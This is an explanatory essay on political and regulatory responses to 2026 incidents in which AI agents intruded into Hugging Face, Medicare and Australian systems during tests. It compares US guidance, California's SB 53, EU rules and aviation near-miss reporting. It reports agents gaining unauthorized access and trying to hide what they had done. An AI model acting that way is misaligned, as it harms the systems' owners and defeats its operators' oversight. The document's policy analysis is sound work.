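Members of Congress from both parties reacted within weeks. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two letters, signed by 51 House Democrats, that called for hearings in August. On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, began an inquiry into OpenAI and called it "reckless" for continuing tests after detecting the agents' behaviour. *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*, a Reuters report published by CNA, notes that two researchers had issued widely shared warnings about human extinction that same week, so the incidents were not the only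 cause of concern.

The senators Liu quotes from the 30 September hearing disagreed about what to do, but none dismissed the breach as harmless. Hawley wanted AI companies to pay for damage their systems cause, as other manufacturers do. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that this put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that slowing down would help China. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government would let AI agents operate unchecked when it restricts the internet so severely.

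The day before the hearing, President Trump and six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on AI safety, which he called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

Concern had evidently risen, but it did not lead to a shared policy. Ernst wanted stronger safeguards and also opposed a pause, which is consistent if she took both AI and China seriously. As with Mythos that spring, how dangerous politicians thought AI was did not reliably predict which rules they would support.

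OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including rules on reporting incidents, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). It may have been sincerely worried, but it may also have preferred one national law to many state laws, or to Hawley's idea of making companies pay for the damage.

Federal agencies were still working on AI incidents in the autumn. On 16 October three of them published guidance for AI companies, and in November the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out plans (described in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*) to revise its main guide to handling computer incidents. This is weaker evidence of lasting concern than it seems, because the White House had asked for such work in July 2025 and NIST held a workshop on it in May 2026, before any of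 the disclosures.

Homeowners' concern about floods faded over years, so a few months is too short a time to show whether concern will last.

### Australia's stronger reaction

Australia did more than the United States, although the intrusion there was probably the least harmful of the four and Albanese described it as minor. The delay seems to have angered his government most. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and reported it on 10 September by emailing a government agency's general address, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays the BBC. The message took several more days to reach the country's cyber security centre. HeadTopics adds that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before OpenAI formally told the government.

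In October a committee with members from both main parties recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to the committee and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a new regulator for AI safety. It will also consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Some reports made the decision sound firmer than it was. Bot Mutiny headlined its article *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), but the recommendation it quoted was that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting. The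 government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders cannot check how dangerous the reviewers thought the incident was.

Australian concern therefore lasted at least into November and was leading towards legislation. The contrast with Washington suggests that officials respond more to whose systems an incident affected than to how dangerous it was. The Hugging Face breach revealed more about what agents can do, but it happened to a private company. Gallagher's homeowners likewise reacted more to floods in their own communities than to those they saw on television. Australia also has no leading AI company to protect, so it has less to lose from strict rules.

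### Which harmless events companies must report

Officials can learn from harmless incidents only if they hear about them. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued guidance on responding to AI incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the guidance uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, which an executive order now requires American agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".

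The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that actions caused by prompt injection do not count, because the guidance treats them as instructed.

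The definition of a control incident is quite broad because it doesn't require harm. The Hugging Face breach would clearly have been one even if the agents had taken nothing. An agent's failed attempt to gain unauthorized access might be a near-miss. Anthropic's cases are harder to classify because the company had told its models to break into something and had not limited where they could look.

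However, the guidance doesn't require companies to report any of this. It asks them to meet their existing legal duties and then to share details of control incidents and near-misses voluntarily. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased systems with reduced safeguards. That is the right target, since three of the four incidents happened in tests of such systems.

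California's law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, is binding but narrower. It took effect in January 2026 and gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency office. Three of the law's four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

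The Hugging Face breach might fit that fourth kind, because the agents tried to hide what they had done and the tests were meant to measure hacking, not deceit. A company's lawyers could still argue that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. The Medicare intrusion would probably fall outside the law.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. It covers near-misses mainly as supporting data for a serious incident, when the company has seen similar patterns before. The breach at Hugging Face could count as serious, but the Act's duties are tied to models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI used the model that did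 most of the damage only internally.

| Rules | Binding? | Must anyone report a near-miss? |
|---|---|---|
| American guidance of 16 October 2026 | No | No, but it asks companies to share them |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only if a model deceives its developer and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but the AI Act makes reporting of serious incidents a duty | Not by itself |
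| Australia's planned rules | Not yet | Undecided |
| American aviation rules | Partly | Yes for certain serious incidents, no for most others |

### The aviation model

People who want more reporting of AI incidents often point to aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

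The Federal Aviation Administration set up a programme for reporting near-misses in aviation in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. Pilots, controllers and mechanics now send in about 100,000 reports a year. NASA removes the names and warns the industry about the dangers it finds. The FAA generally does not punish an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

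Most of this reporting is voluntary. The law separately requires airlines and pilots to notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, including some in which a pilot had to act on an alarm to avoid a collision.

There is already some evidence that sharing incidents helps AI companies too. Unlike the TWA crew, Anthropic had the chance to learn from others. It started its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and found all three of its own incidents by the next day. Without that announcement, its models' intrusions might have stayed hidden for much longer.

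Aviation's reporting system does not transfer perfectly to AI. A pilot who reports a mistake is one of hundreds of thousands, so removing her name protects her. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and anyone who follows the industry could often guess which one a report described. AI companies also risk more than a suspended licence, since a disclosure can affect lawsuits and share sales. Australia plans to offer some protection from penalties to companies that report promptly, as aviation does. Hawley's proposal could make companies less willing to report voluntarily, although lawmakers could follow aviation and protect only reports of events that did no harm.

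California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI did not discover until August what its agent had done in June. A company that rarely examines its agents' records would have little to report and would look safer than a careful rival. Any rule that requires companies to report near-misses must therefore also require companies to look for them. The American guidance recommends the necessary monitoring but does not require it.

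Voluntary reports also cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people kept quiet. Somebody also has to study the data that comes in, which the FAA largely failed to do with its radar records near Reagan National Airport. AI regulators could borrow the nuclear regulators' method and estimate how likely an incident was to have been worse. For an agent that got into a statistics portal, they could ask what it would have found if Australia had kept patient records there.
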